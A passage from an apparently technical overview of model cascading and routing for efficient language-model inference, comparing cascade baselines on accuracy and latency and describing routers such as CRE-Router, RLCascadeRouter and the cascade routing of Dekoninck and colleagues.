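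These baselines are weak, however. In the first test, the 4-billion-parameter model alone got 78.8% in 9.8 seconds, and it was also one of the four sizes in the second test. If the prompts were the same, both cascades did worse than one of their own models. On MedMCQA, HARISSA also did worse than the single model, with 60.2% in 7.1 seconds compared with 63.6% in 7.8 seconds.

The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes CRE-Router, which first chooses a model for each group of similar questions and then checks individual answers. The first step avoids running a cheap model on groups of questions it usually fails, and the second catches its remaining mistakes. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to decide after each answer whether to stop and, if not, which model to try next.

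The cascade routing of Dekoninck and colleagues matched or beat the better of its two parts in all six tests above. On the four tests without a nearly ideal predictor, it led by only 0.1 to 1.3 points.
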